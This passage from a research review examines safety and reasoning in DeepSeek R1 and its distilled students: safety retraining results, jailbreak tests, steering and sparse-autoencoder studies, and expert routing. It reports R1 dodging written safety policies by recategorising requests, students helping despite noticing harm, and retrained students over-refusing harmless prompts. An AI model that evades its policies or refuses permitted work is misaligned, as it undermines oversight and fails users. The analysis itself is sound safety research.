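| Safety training | None documented | Reasoning about written policies |
| Architecture | Dense | Mixture-of-experts |
| Parameters | 8 billion | 20 billion |
| Developer of the base model | Meta | OpenAI |
| Prompts in the sentence test | 32 that divided its own traces | 32 that divided its own traces |

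Safety training is probably the strongest alternative explanation. GPT-OSS-20B works through written policies in its reasoning trace, and that alone could spread its decision over several sentences. A model trained with reinforcement learning only on mathematics might decide whether to refuse as early as the distilled student does.

The prompts may matter too. The three examples printed for the student openly ask for something harmful or deceptive, while those for GPT-OSS-20B are more ambiguous and could be innocent. An ambiguous request gives any model more to reason about. The plots also show each sentence's relative position in the trace, so a gradual decline in a short trace may cover only a few sentences.

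Yamaguchi and colleagues single out model size as a reason for caution. *aiXamine* (2026), which compared the safety of models of different sizes within the same families, concludes that post-training affects safety more than size does, although models below a certain size struggle to learn complex safety behaviour. This makes size a less likely explanation, but the evaluation measured how safely models behave, not when refusals are decided.

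Running the sentence test on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B would remove several of these differences, because they share a base model.

### Whether the pattern comes from R1

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students inherited the link between certain openings and refusal from R1, since both learned from text that came out of R1's training. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not test R1 and tried transferring the openings only from the Llama student to the Qwen student.

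The result has other possible explanations. Any language model may be more likely to refuse after an opening that describes a worrying request. Both students were also trained on the same samples, most of which are solved problems. If these samples often begin by starting on the task in the first person, both students could have learned that such an opening leads to a solution, without copying any of R1's refusals. DeepSeek's preference for a first-person style may therefore have affected safety.

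A direct test would run the same 28 openings on R1 and on Qwen3-8B, which had a different teacher. At 15 completions per opening, that is 420 completions per model. If R1 responds as its students do and Qwen3-8B does not, inheritance becomes the best explanation. If all of them respond alike, the effect is probably common to many language models. A different pattern in R1 would be harder to interpret, because the students' reasoning samples came from Dev2, which preceded R1's safety training.

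*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) shows that safety can pass from teacher to student, but the transfer required both on-policy distillation and a teacher whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. Two Llama students from a different family than the teacher gained less robust safety than the teacher had. DeepSeek's students trained only on finished text and belong to different families than R1, so they lacked two of the conditions that helped in that study.

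### Retraining the students to refuse

A student that complies with a harmful request may still recognise the harm. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, collected requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B had answered harmfully, then showed it each request again with its own trace and asked for a safety check. It identified the risk in 82 per cent of the requests from AdvBench, a set of direct requests, and in 45 per cent of those from WildJailbreak. These figures suggest that the student has some knowledge of risk that it often fails to use, though they don't measure how often it would also flag a harmless request.

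Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, noticed something similar in the parent model, R1, which often mentioned a danger in its trace and then helped anyway. They first gave R1 written safety policies to apply, but it sometimes avoided them by reasoning that a request belonged in a less restricted category. They therefore chose clearly unacceptable prompts and instructed R1 to look for risks while thinking and to refuse explicitly if it found an obvious one. After discarding responses without a clear refusal, they had 15,000 examples, 10,000 for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks.

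They fine-tuned five students on these examples for one epoch and called the results RealSafe-R1. Despite the name, they did not retrain R1 itself. The table gives the students' scores before and after, with the reasoning average calculated from AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench:

| Student | Compliance score, direct harmful requests | Unsafe prompts fully refused (%) | Safe prompts fully refused (%) | Reasoning average (%) |
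|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 35.5 → 85.5 | 18.0 → 72.0 | 40.8 → 38.8 |
| 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 35.5 → 98.0 | 8.4 → 88.8 | 59.5 → 58.5 |
| 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 6.8 → 35.6 | 55.4 → 54.6 |
| 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 4.8 → 23.6 | 68.0 → 69.1 |
| 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 26.5 → 81.0 | 4.8 → 18.8 | 71.0 → 69.9 |

The safe and unsafe prompts come from XSTest, a benchmark whose safe prompts sound dangerous. Retraining also helped against jailbreaks, though less completely. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, the 32B student's compliance score fell from 0.73 to 0.27.

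The rise in refusals of safe prompts seems too large in the smaller students to call slight, as Zhang, Zeng and colleagues do. The retrained 7B student refuses 98.0 per cent of unsafe prompts and 88.8 per cent of safe ones, so it now refuses almost anything that sounds dangerous. The gap between the two rates fell from 27 points before retraining to 9. It also shrank in the 1.5B student, but in the 32B student it grew from 22 to 62 points. A researcher who tested the retraining only on the 7B student would reject it for reasons that might not apply to a larger model. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the excessive refusals may come from the lack of harmless prompts in the training data.

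Reasoning performance changed little, with the average across the four tests moving by between −1.9 and +1.2 points. The paper's own averages look slightly better because they include TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which every student improved. On LiveCodeBench, all five students lost between 0.6 and 3.6 points.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the small loss in reasoning to the use of examples from R1, whose text resembles what the students already write. Two later papers support this explanation. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), ordinary safety examples made another small model, s1.1-7B, safer but worse at reasoning, while examples rewritten in the model's own style preserved its reasoning. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) go further and have each student write its own safety examples. They argue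 that any outside teacher moves the student further from its normal output than necessary.

### The same retraining on students and parent

Zhang and colleagues, the China Unicom team behind the Chinese-language safety test, retrained all six students and the full R1, updating every parameter of each model. They built about 50,000 training samples, some on risky topics such as discrimination and others with step-by-step reasoning to preserve the models' abilities. The project is a rare direct test of whether safety training that works on the students also works on R1.

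The scores for R1 before retraining come from the team's earlier study, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). The scores for the retrained R1 are calculated from the averages for the six students and for all seven models, and they match the gains in accuracy and refusals that the later paper reports for R1.

| Measure | Six students, average (%) | Change (points) | R1 (%) | Change (points) |
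|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on risky content, correct | 74.0 → 83.1 | +9.1 | 71.4 → 91.7 | +20.3 |
| Risky questions refused | 59.4 → 66.9 | +7.6 | 67.6 → 81.0 | +13.4 |
| Responsible replies | 50.7 → 65.9 | +15.2 | 67.2 → 78.8 | +11.7 |
| Harmful replies | 3.1 → 1.6 | −1.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 |

(The earlier study lists no harmful replies from R1, so the 0.7 per cent that follows from the later paper's averages probably reflects an arithmetic slip. The later paper also says in its text that refusals across all seven models rose by 18.39 points, but its table gives 8.39.)

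The remedy improved both the parent, R1, and the students, but the students' results were a poor guide to how much R1 would improve. R1 gained more than twice as much as the average student on the multiple-choice questions, but less than the average student on responsible replies, where it had started well ahead.

Some of R1's gain on the multiple-choice questions may come from learning to answer in the required format rather than from recognizing risk better. In one example from the earlier study, about a territorial dispute, R1 gave a safe reply but did not choose an option, which presumably counted as wrong. If R1 had been avoiding such questions, the change in format could partly explain why its accuracy on questions about inciting separatism rose by 72 points after retraining, the largest gain in any category.

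On reasoning, the parent and students again look similar. Zhang and colleagues give the extreme changes for each test:

| Test | Largest loss (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3.1 (8B student) | 1.1 (14B student) |
| GPQA | 1.8 (R1) | 5.0 (14B student) |
| LiveCodeBench | 4.1 | None |

R1 lost the most on GPQA, but only 1.8 points. On LiveCodeBench, every model lost between 0.3 and 4.1 points. R1 therefore seems to have lost no more reasoning ability than its students, though changes this small could be due to chance, since each model was run only once.

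The experiment's basic design is sound for testing transfer, because all seven models had the same training samples, the same kind of fine-tuning and the same tests. It is weaker at showing what the fine-tuning taught them. The team chose training topics to address failures found with the same benchmark, and didn't test the models on jailbreaks or on harmless questions that sound risky. R1 may therefore have become overcautious, as the RealSafe-R1 7B student did, without these tests detecting it. Greater caution can't explain the multiple-choice gains, because a model has to choose the right option to score. The team also didn't fine-tune a control model on the reasoning samples alone, which would have shown how much the safety samples contributed.

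No study from 2026 seems to have repeated this comparison. Miao and colleagues retrained the 8B and 70B students and two dense Qwen3 models to add a safety check between the reasoning trace and the answer. In the 8B student, the rate of unsafe answers fell by an average of 25 points on harmful requests and 37 points on jailbreaks. Lee and colleagues also used R1-Distill and Qwen3 models, and neither study retrained R1.

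### Other retrained versions of R1

Two other groups have retrained the full R1, with different ideas of what it should refuse. Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* describes safety fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning for safety. The resulting model needs at least eight Huawei servers to run. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that it blocks nearly all of 14 common kinds of threat but only a little over 40 per cent of jailbreak attempts, and stays within 1 per cent of R1 on several tests of general ability. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, writes that Huawei claims nearly complete success in preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics. All these results come from the developers, who do not describe retraining a distilled student in the same way.

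The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship, and tested the resulting model, *R1 1776*, on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. It then released *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, a student distilled from the retrained model. Comparing this student with DeepSeek's own 70B student on the same questions would help show whether a change in the parent's refusals reaches a student through distillation.

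## What distillation changes inside a dense model

Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's samples may have built new mechanisms for reasoning, or it may have taught the student to use mechanisms that Qwen or Llama already had. The answer affects how far a student's internals can stand in for R1's. To see what fine-tuning changed inside a student, researchers can run the student and its base model on the same text and compare their activations token by token. Safety retraining changed how often the students refuse, but refusal counts can't show these internal changes.

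### Features that are stronger in the student

A sparse autoencoder gives each of its features a direction and rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few of them, in amounts called feature activations. Autoencoders trained on two different models are hard to compare, because each learns its own set of features. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set for both models, with a separate direction in each. If $a^B$ and $a^S$ are the activations of the base model and the student at the same token, the crosscoder computes

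$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W^B_{enc}\,a^B + W^S_{enc}\,a^S + b_{enc}\right), \qquad \hat a^B = W^B_{dec}\,f + b^B_{dec}, \qquad \hat a^S = W^S_{dec}\,f + b^S_{dec}$$

Training makes the reconstructions $\hat a^B$ and $\hat a^S$ accurate while penalising feature activations, so only a few features are active at once. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the student, its direction in the base model shrinks towards zero. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, used this to find out which features belong to the student. For feature $k$, with directions $d_k^B$ and $d_k^S$ in the two models, their measure is equivalent to

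$$N_k = \frac{\|d_k^S\|}{\|d_k^B\| + \|d_k^S\|}$$

A feature that both models use equally scores 0.5, and one found only in the student scores 1. If the student's direction is three times as long as the base model's, the score is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75.

One study trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on the middle layers of the 1.5B, 7B and 14B students and their base models. The 400 million training tokens were half general text and half R1 reasoning traces. Each feature received a score, with higher scores for features more specific to the student. Most scored close to 0.5, so a student and its base share most of their features. The average was highest for the 14B student, which may mean that larger students develop more features of their own, though the comparison covers only three models. The features most specific to the students included one for noticing a possible mistake, often at the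 word "wait", and one for checking a result.

To test whether such features have any effect, Baek and Tegmark set them to zero and measured how strongly each model then favoured words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "However". This tendency fell sharply in the student and hardly changed in the base model. Part of this difference follows from the choice of features, because the experiment removed only those that scored above 0.5, whose directions are longer in the student. Zeroing a feature that scores 0.75, for example, moves the student's activations three times as far as the base model's.

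A stronger test is to add a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. A direction used this way is called a steering vector. In one published example, Baek and Tegmark asked a student for the next number after 1, 2, 3. Without steering, it wrote 289 words and answered 6. With the self-reflection feature added, it wrote 970 words, repeatedly expressed doubt and answered 4. They call this over-thinking, although the longer response gave the correct answer. On an algebra problem, adding a deduction feature cut the response from 842 words to 461 with the same solution.

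### Features that respond to cue words

Baek and Tegmark looked for reasoning features partly by checking which features fire on words like "Wait". A feature found this way may respond to the word alone, whether or not the model is reconsidering anything. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning data.

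In each combination, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning text and ordinary text. They found the words that most strongly activated each feature and inserted a few of them into text without reasoning, for example three single words or one three-word phrase. This activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, a language model wrote ordinary passages that activated them and reworded reasoning passages so that the meaning stayed the same but the feature was no longer active, and no feature passed every test.

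Ma and colleagues also explain why sparse autoencoders may favour cue words. Suppose the activations for reasoning text have two parts. One is a cue that is always the same, such as the direction for "wait". The other varies with the wording and the problem, and is spread over $n$ directions. Many autoencoders are trained with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total feature activation. In the simplest case, where the features line up with these directions, the penalty reduces each part by $\lambda/2$ and removes anything smaller. If the varying part has overall size $b$, the expected energy (squared length) that survives is at most

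$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

If the cue and the varying part both have size 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue shrinks to 0.75. If the varying part is spread over 16 directions, $u$ is 1 and at most 48 per cent of its energy survives. Over 144 directions, $u$ is 3 and at most 0.3 per cent survives. The autoencoder then represents reasoning text mainly by its cue, even if the model's activations contain far more than the cue.

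This model is idealised, and Ma and colleagues offer it as motivation for their tests. Their standard is also strict, since it requires a single feature to follow reasoning however it is worded, while a language model might reason with many features together. Their results are a reason to distrust labels such as "self-reflection" on individual features, including those in the Llama Scope set for the 8B student, until someone has tested those features by inserting the cue words. The results don't show that the students lack internal mechanisms for reasoning.

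### A direction that the base model already had

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked at activations from before the cue word appears. R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked to try another approach. The researchers then computed a steering vector as a difference between two averages:

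$$v = \text{mean activation shortly before backtracking} - \text{mean activation over the traces}$$

The vector worked best when computed from activations at layer 10 of 32, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence. A second vector was computed from the activations of the student's base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same traces. Adding either vector to the student made it backtrack much more, with about equal effect, but adding either to the base model produced no backtracking.

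The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The base model's vector didn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so the objection about cue words applies less to it than to features that activate on the words themselves.

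Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing direction. The base model never backtracked, but when it processed the student's text, its activations contained information about the moments before backtracking. The student seems to use the same information when generating its next tokens. We don't know what the direction represents, though it may be uncertainty about the last step.

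The direction accounts for only part of the behaviour. It was present in much of the text, including places where the student didn't backtrack, and the student sometimes backtracked without it. Random noise also raised the share of "wait" in the output, though by less. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking in the steered text by counting "wait" and "hmm", so the experiment doesn't show that the extra backtracking led to better answers. They tested one student and describe the result as an existence proof.

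This finding is compatible with Baek and Tegmark's. The base model may already have a feature that detects doubtful steps, and distillation may have added another that turns this detection into "Wait". Running a crosscoder on Ward and colleagues' traces would test this explanation. If it is right, the crosscoder would find a feature shared by both models a few tokens before "Wait" and a feature unique to the distilled model at the word itself.

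### What small students keep when the teacher stops reasoning

Kim and colleagues also examined the weights of the small models they trained on teachers mixed from a reasoning model and a chat model. These students are chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, not DeepSeek's students, so the experiment shows what passes from a reasoning model to a still smaller one. In two of the three cases, the reasoning model is an R1-Distill model.

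Low-rank adaptation restricted each change to a weight matrix to 16 directions. Kim and colleagues compared two trained models by how far these directions overlap. If the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the directions from the two models, the overlap is

$$\phi = \frac{\|U_1^{\top} U_2\|_F^2}{16}$$

This value is 1 if both changes use the same 16 directions. For random directions, it is 16 divided by the matrix's output size, or about 0.016 for a size of 1,024.

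As the chat model's share of the teacher grew, each teacher stopped reasoning at length quite abruptly. With R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the reasoning half, the proportion of responses containing a marked-off reasoning trace fell by 90 percentage points when the chat model's share rose from 20 to 40 per cent. The directions in the students' weights changed most at about the same point. Students of teachers that still reasoned at length shared 5 to 8 of their 16 directions, while students of teachers with more of the chat model had largely lost these shared directions.

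Kim and colleagues removed these shared directions from students whose teacher was the pure reasoning model, then counted words such as "wait" and "recheck". As controls, they removed other parts of the same weight changes. The table shows the percentage of these words that remained, averaged over three students:

| Directions removed | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as teacher (%) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking as teacher (%) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B as teacher (%) |
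|---|---|---|---|
| Shared directions | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Directions outside the shared ones | 68 | 51 | 118 |
| Strongest directions of the change | 28 | 6 | 11 |
| Random directions within the change | 29 | 4 | 24 |

Removing the shared directions nearly eliminated the words for every teacher. But with Qwen3 as the teacher, removing random directions from the change worked almost as well, so the shared directions may matter in that case only because they contain most of what the student learned. Removing the shared directions had a clearly larger effect than removing the strongest directions for all three students of the 1.5B teacher, but for only one of the three students of the 8B teacher.

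Adding the shared directions to students trained on short answers worked less well. At double strength, the directions restored the hesitation words early in the response, but the students then tended to loop. With the 1.5B teacher, the share of responses that finished fell from 95 to 13.5 per cent, and with the other two teachers it fell to 0.1 per cent.

The accuracy results limit what can be concluded about reasoning from the study. Distillation from the pure reasoning models lowered the small students' average score on MATH-500 problems from 26.9 to 13.9 per cent. Removing the shared directions raised it to 24.7, and no edit raised it above the original 26.9. DeepSeek's students, by contrast, became much better at mathematics, so the directions that carry hesitation, format and length in a 1B model may be of little help in finding where a 32B student stores its extra ability.

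Kim and colleagues cite a similar result on a distilled model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) breaks down the change that fine-tuning made to the model's computations into sparse features, and 2.4 per cent of those features were necessary and sufficient for it to produce hesitation words such as "wait". Hesitation is evidently a small part of what a student learns, which makes it easy to study but a poor proxy for the rest.

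### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, measured accuracy directly and compared distilled models with reinforcement-learned ones. They used a constructive form of model diffing, the study of what training changed between two models. They tried to rebuild the trained model's performance by steering its base model, without changing any weights. Any performance they could recover this way reflects something the base model could, in some sense, already do.

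The first version appeared in October 2025, and a substantially revised one appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In the revised version, the reasoning model first generates solutions to several thousand questions. A very small sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences in these solutions into a few types, such as calculating or restating the problem. The researchers then run the base model on the solutions and note each position where it would have produced a different next token. For each sentence type, they train one steering vector that makes the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token at those positions, along with a small network that sets the vector's strength.

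At test time the base model writes the answer. The reasoning model follows along, and its activations determine which vector to add and when. If this combination performs as well as the reasoning model, then the reasoning model's advantage lies mostly in its timing. The measure is the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy of steered base} - \text{accuracy of base}}{\text{accuracy of reasoning model} - \text{accuracy of base}}$$

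Venhoff and colleagues tested nine reasoning models: four from Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained only with reinforcement learning, four R1-Distill students (1.5B, 8B, 14B and 32B), and QwQ-32B. Steering recovered an average of about 76 per cent of the gap for the models trained with reinforcement learning, but only about 8.5 per cent for the students across all three benchmarks in the results table. The abstract's figure of 11 per cent for the students matches the average on two of those benchmarks.

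The 32B models share the base Qwen2.5-32B. Their results on MATH500 were:

| Reasoning model | Base (%) | Steered base (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | (81.8 − 61.1)/(95.8 − 61.1) = 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | (66.4 − 61.0)/(97.5 − 61.0) = 15% |

Steering added 20.7 points in the first case and 5.4 in the second. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly taught Open-Reasoner-Zero when to use abilities that Qwen2.5 already had, while distillation gave the student something that Qwen2.5 lacked. Kim and colleagues cite the study as evidence that distillation can add new mechanisms.

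### What changed between the two versions

The October 2025 version reached a different conclusion about distilled models. It tested the same four students and QwQ-32B, but no Open-Reasoner-Zero model. It argued that reasoning models in general learn when to use abilities they already have, and suggested that distillation may also mainly teach this. The revision kept the title, so readers can't tell from the title which of the two claims a citation refers to.

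| | October 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Four students, QwQ-32B | The same, with four Open-Reasoner-Zero models |
| Prompt for the base model | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Gives only the question |
| Source of training solutions | MMLU-Pro, a general exam set | Mostly mathematics and science questions |
| Strength of steering | Tries several settings and keeps the token the reasoning model finds likeliest | Predicted from the base model's activations |
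| Extra vector for general style | Yes | No |
| Gap recovered on MATH500, 32B student | 57% | 15% |
| Gap recovered on MATH500, QwQ-32B | 91% | Low, like the students |

The recovery dropped partly because the reasoning models scored higher in the second version. The 32B student rose from 86.0 to 97.5 per cent on MATH500, which widened the gap that steering had to close. With the October base score of 59.4 and gain of 15.2 points, recovery for a student at 97.5 would have been 15.2/(97.5 − 59.4), or 40 per cent. The rest of the drop comes from the smaller gain.

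The earlier method of choosing the steering strength may also have inflated the gain. For the smaller models, it searched over ten strengths and five ranges of tokens, in effect using the reasoning model to select the best next token from the results. Some of the recovered accuracy could therefore have come from the reasoning model's token choices rather than from steering. With a narrower search, recovery for the 14B student on MATH500 fell from 58.2 to 38.7 per cent.

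The October version's controls also weaken its claim about timing. With QwQ-32B as the reasoning model, the full method raised the base model's score on MATH500 from 63.4 to 84.4 per cent. The general style vector alone, which constantly pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's way of writing, raised it to 76.8, nearly two-thirds of the gain. Choosing the sentence type at random gave 77.8, so choosing correctly added 6.6 points, about half as much as the style vector.

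Hu and colleagues rely on the October version for their claim that "RL-trained models" learn when to use existing abilities. The revision supports that claim better than the original did. Papers that cited the October version for the same claim about R1-Distill models now rely on a conclusion that the revision changed.

### Whether the training method explains the split

Most of the comparisons between the two groups differ in more than training method. At 1.5B, the Open-Reasoner-Zero model scores 58.6 per cent and the student 93.4, so steering has much less to recover in the first case. The two also have different base models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for the student and the general Qwen2.5-1.5B for the other. The 8B student is the only Llama model in the study, and the 14B student has no reinforcement-learned counterpart of its size. This leaves the 32B pair, which shares a base model and has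 final MATH500 accuracies within two points. It is good evidence of a difference between those two models, but a single pair is limited evidence about the training methods in general.

Low recovery can also mean that the steering vectors were poor, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, and several details of the study make this plausible. The reasoning models' solutions were cut off at 2,048 tokens during training. DeepSeek's mathematics samples average about 6,100 tokens, so the students' vectors were probably trained on few examples from the later parts of a long trace, where checking and backtracking are common. The sorting of sentences was also very coarse for the 14B student. On MATH500, 82 per cent of the steering used a vector for restating the problem and 17 per cent used one for remarks about the model's own thinking, with almost none for calculation. In the 7B Open-Reasoner-Zero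 model, by contrast, the three most common types all concerned analysis or calculation and together made up 69 per cent.

A small change to the weights can also have effects that a few steering vectors cannot reproduce. Venhoff and colleagues cite work in which a rank-1 adapter, which makes the smallest possible low-rank change to each weight matrix, recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the gain from fine-tuning a model to reason. According to Hu and colleagues, that adapter covered all layers. A student may therefore have learned something that steering at a single layer misses but that involves few new mechanisms.

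Other research does point to a difference between distillation and reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which fine-tuning and distillation produced a group of new attention heads that contributed to reasoning. Reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's algorithm activated far fewer new heads and adjusted them repeatedly during training. This evidence fits the 2026 result but doesn't depend on steering vectors. It also fits the finding that distillation increases the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts, while reinforcement learning often doesn't.

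### Which group R1 would join

The sharp distinction between imitation and reinforcement learning is less useful once QwQ-32B is included. QwQ-32B had both kinds of training but behaved like the students, so reinforcement learning after fine-tuning evidently doesn't make a model recoverable by this method. R1 also had both, so this evidence suggests it would behave like QwQ-32B and its own students.

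If it did, the students would be a better guide to R1's internals than Open-Reasoner-Zero, even though DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to them. However, QwQ-32B is only one model, and it resembles the students in writing style as well as in training. Remarks such as "wait" or "let me think" were among the three sentence types that triggered the most steering in QwQ-32B and two of the four students, but not in any Open-Reasoner-Zero model. Steering may fail on this style of writing, whatever training produced it.

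Most of R1's fine-tuning samples came from Dev2, which shares its base model, V3-Base, whereas R1's students imitated a much larger model from another family. V3-Base may therefore have needed fewer new mechanisms to write like Dev2 than Qwen or Llama needed to write like R1. If so, steering would recover more of the gap for R1 than for any student.

DeepSeek's released weights would allow a direct test, because R1-Zero and R1 share a base model and only R1 was fine-tuned on examples. High recovery for R1-Zero and low recovery for R1 would suggest that fine-tuning lowers recovery at full size too. If recovery were high for both, the students' low recovery would more likely come from their smaller base models or from copying an unfamiliar teacher.

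## What can be seen only in the full mixture-of-experts model

R1 and its distilled students all have activations and attention heads, so an experiment on these could in principle give the same result in each model. But the students have no routers or experts, so researchers have to study R1 or another mixture-of-experts model to find out whether R1 sends its reasoning to particular experts.

### How R1 chooses its experts

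After the attention step, each layer of a language model passes every token's vector through a feed-forward network. A dense model has one such network per layer. R1 has the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, in which the first three of the 61 layers are dense. Each of the other 58 has 257 smaller networks called experts. One shared expert processes every token, and a router picks eight of the 256 routed experts for each token.

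DeepSeek (2024) gives the procedure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The router compares the token's vector $u$ with a learned vector $e_i$ for each expert, which produces a score between 0 and 1. It adds a bias $b_i$ to each score and picks the eight experts with the highest totals. The bias affects only this choice, because the weights $g_i$ of the chosen experts come from the original scores:

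$$s_i = \text{Sigmoid}(u^\top e_i), \qquad g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{chosen}} s_j}, \qquad u' = u + \text{FFN}_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} g_i\,\text{FFN}_i(u)$$

Here is an invented layer with four routed experts, of which the router picks two:

| Expert | Score | Bias | Total | Chosen | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.80/1.35 = 0.59 |
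| B | 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.56 | No | – |
| C | 0.55 | +0.03 | 0.58 | Yes | 0.55/1.35 = 0.41 |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | No | – |

Without the biases, the router would have picked B instead of C. The biases keep the experts about equally busy. After each pretraining step, DeepSeek lowered the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raised the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. It took this method from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Developers more often add a second loss that penalises uneven use, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek kept a very weak loss of this kind to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, so it is wrong to say that V3 has no balance loss, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

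The biases balance the load across a whole batch of texts, not within each text, so an expert can specialise in code, for example, as long as it gets an average amount of work across the batch. In tests on 16B models, DeepSeek found more specialisation with this method than with the usual load-balancing loss.

Routing also partly reflects DeepSeek's hardware. The company spread each layer's experts over eight servers and sent each token to at most four of them, chosen by the two highest expert scores on each server. A high-scoring expert can therefore go unused because the other experts on its server scored low.

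A dense student has no router, so a claim about a particular expert in R1 does not apply to it. Some group of neurons in the student might do similar work, but searching for one could neither confirm nor refute the claim. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) sets out to characterise the thinking mechanisms of DeepSeek-R1 and describes the model's mixture-of-experts design, but its experiments use the 14B and 8B students, so they provide no evidence about that design.

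### Sparse autoencoders on the full R1

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two sparse autoencoders trained on activations from R1, the 671B model. One uses activations from Goodfire's own reasoning data, and the other uses activations from OpenR1-Math, a large public set of mathematical reasoning. Their features include ones for backtracking, division and answering quickly. Goodfire released both autoencoders and, for researchers who can't run R1, databases of the text that most strongly activates each feature.

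Steering R1 with these features worked differently from steering models that don't reason at length. Goodfire usually steers from the first token of a response, but steering R1 worked only after it had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95 per cent of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Near the end of this opening, Goodfire found tokens with unusually strong activations, which in other models appear at the start of a response. Goodfire hypothesises that these openings were so common in R1's training data that R1 treats them as part of the prompt.

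R1 also responded unexpectedly to being steered too strongly. In most models, strengthening a feature makes the output focus more and more on one subject until it becomes incoherent. With some features, R1 first returned to its original behaviour and became incoherent only when Goodfire increased the strength further. Goodfire suggests that R1 may detect its own confusion and correct for it, perhaps because its training rewarded noticing when an approach isn't working.

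Goodfire calls this "early work" and has not systematically studied how often either effect occurs or why. Hu and colleagues nevertheless list both as traits of large reasoning models in general, citing only Goodfire.

Researchers have steered the distilled students successfully too, but Goodfire compared R1 only with non-reasoning models, so there is no like-for-like comparison of R1 and its students. One fairly easy comparison would be to steer a student from its first token, which fails in R1. The students learned from the same fine-tuning samples as R1, so if a common opening in those samples causes the failure, steering the student should fail too. If it works, the cause is more likely to be R1's base model or its final reinforcement learning.

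### Experts that respond to meaning

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, tested whether R1's routing depends on what a word means or only on the word itself. They used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, sometimes in the same sense and sometimes in different senses, and counted how many experts the two uses had in common. Since models differ in their number of experts, they adjusted for chance:

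$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed overlap} - \text{expected overlap}}{\text{maximum overlap} - \text{expected overlap}}$$

Two random sets of eight experts drawn from 256 share 8 × 8/256 = 0.25 experts on average. If two uses of a word share four experts in R1, the score is (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) = 0.48.

Expert overlap was higher when the word had the same sense, and this difference was larger in R1 than in two Mixtral models, which route each token to two of eight experts. R1's routing therefore seems to follow meaning more closely. Olson and colleagues say they can't tell whether this comes from R1's training or from its larger number of experts. Running the test on DeepSeek-V3-Base would help settle this, because it has the same number of experts as R1 but none of its reasoning training.

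They also looked for experts tied to ways of reasoning. They had R1 play a game in which it formed and tested hypotheses about the settings needed to activate a reactor, and they trained a sparse autoencoder on its layer-7 activations. One feature was active on "Wait" and also on words such as "bet", "probably" and "attempt". They examined ten of the tokens that activated it, and experts 133 and 136 were each among the five most frequently chosen experts for eight of them. Their preprint dates from February 2025, and Goodfire's post cites later work, so Goodfire's claim to the "first ever" sparse autoencoders on R1 is probably wrong.

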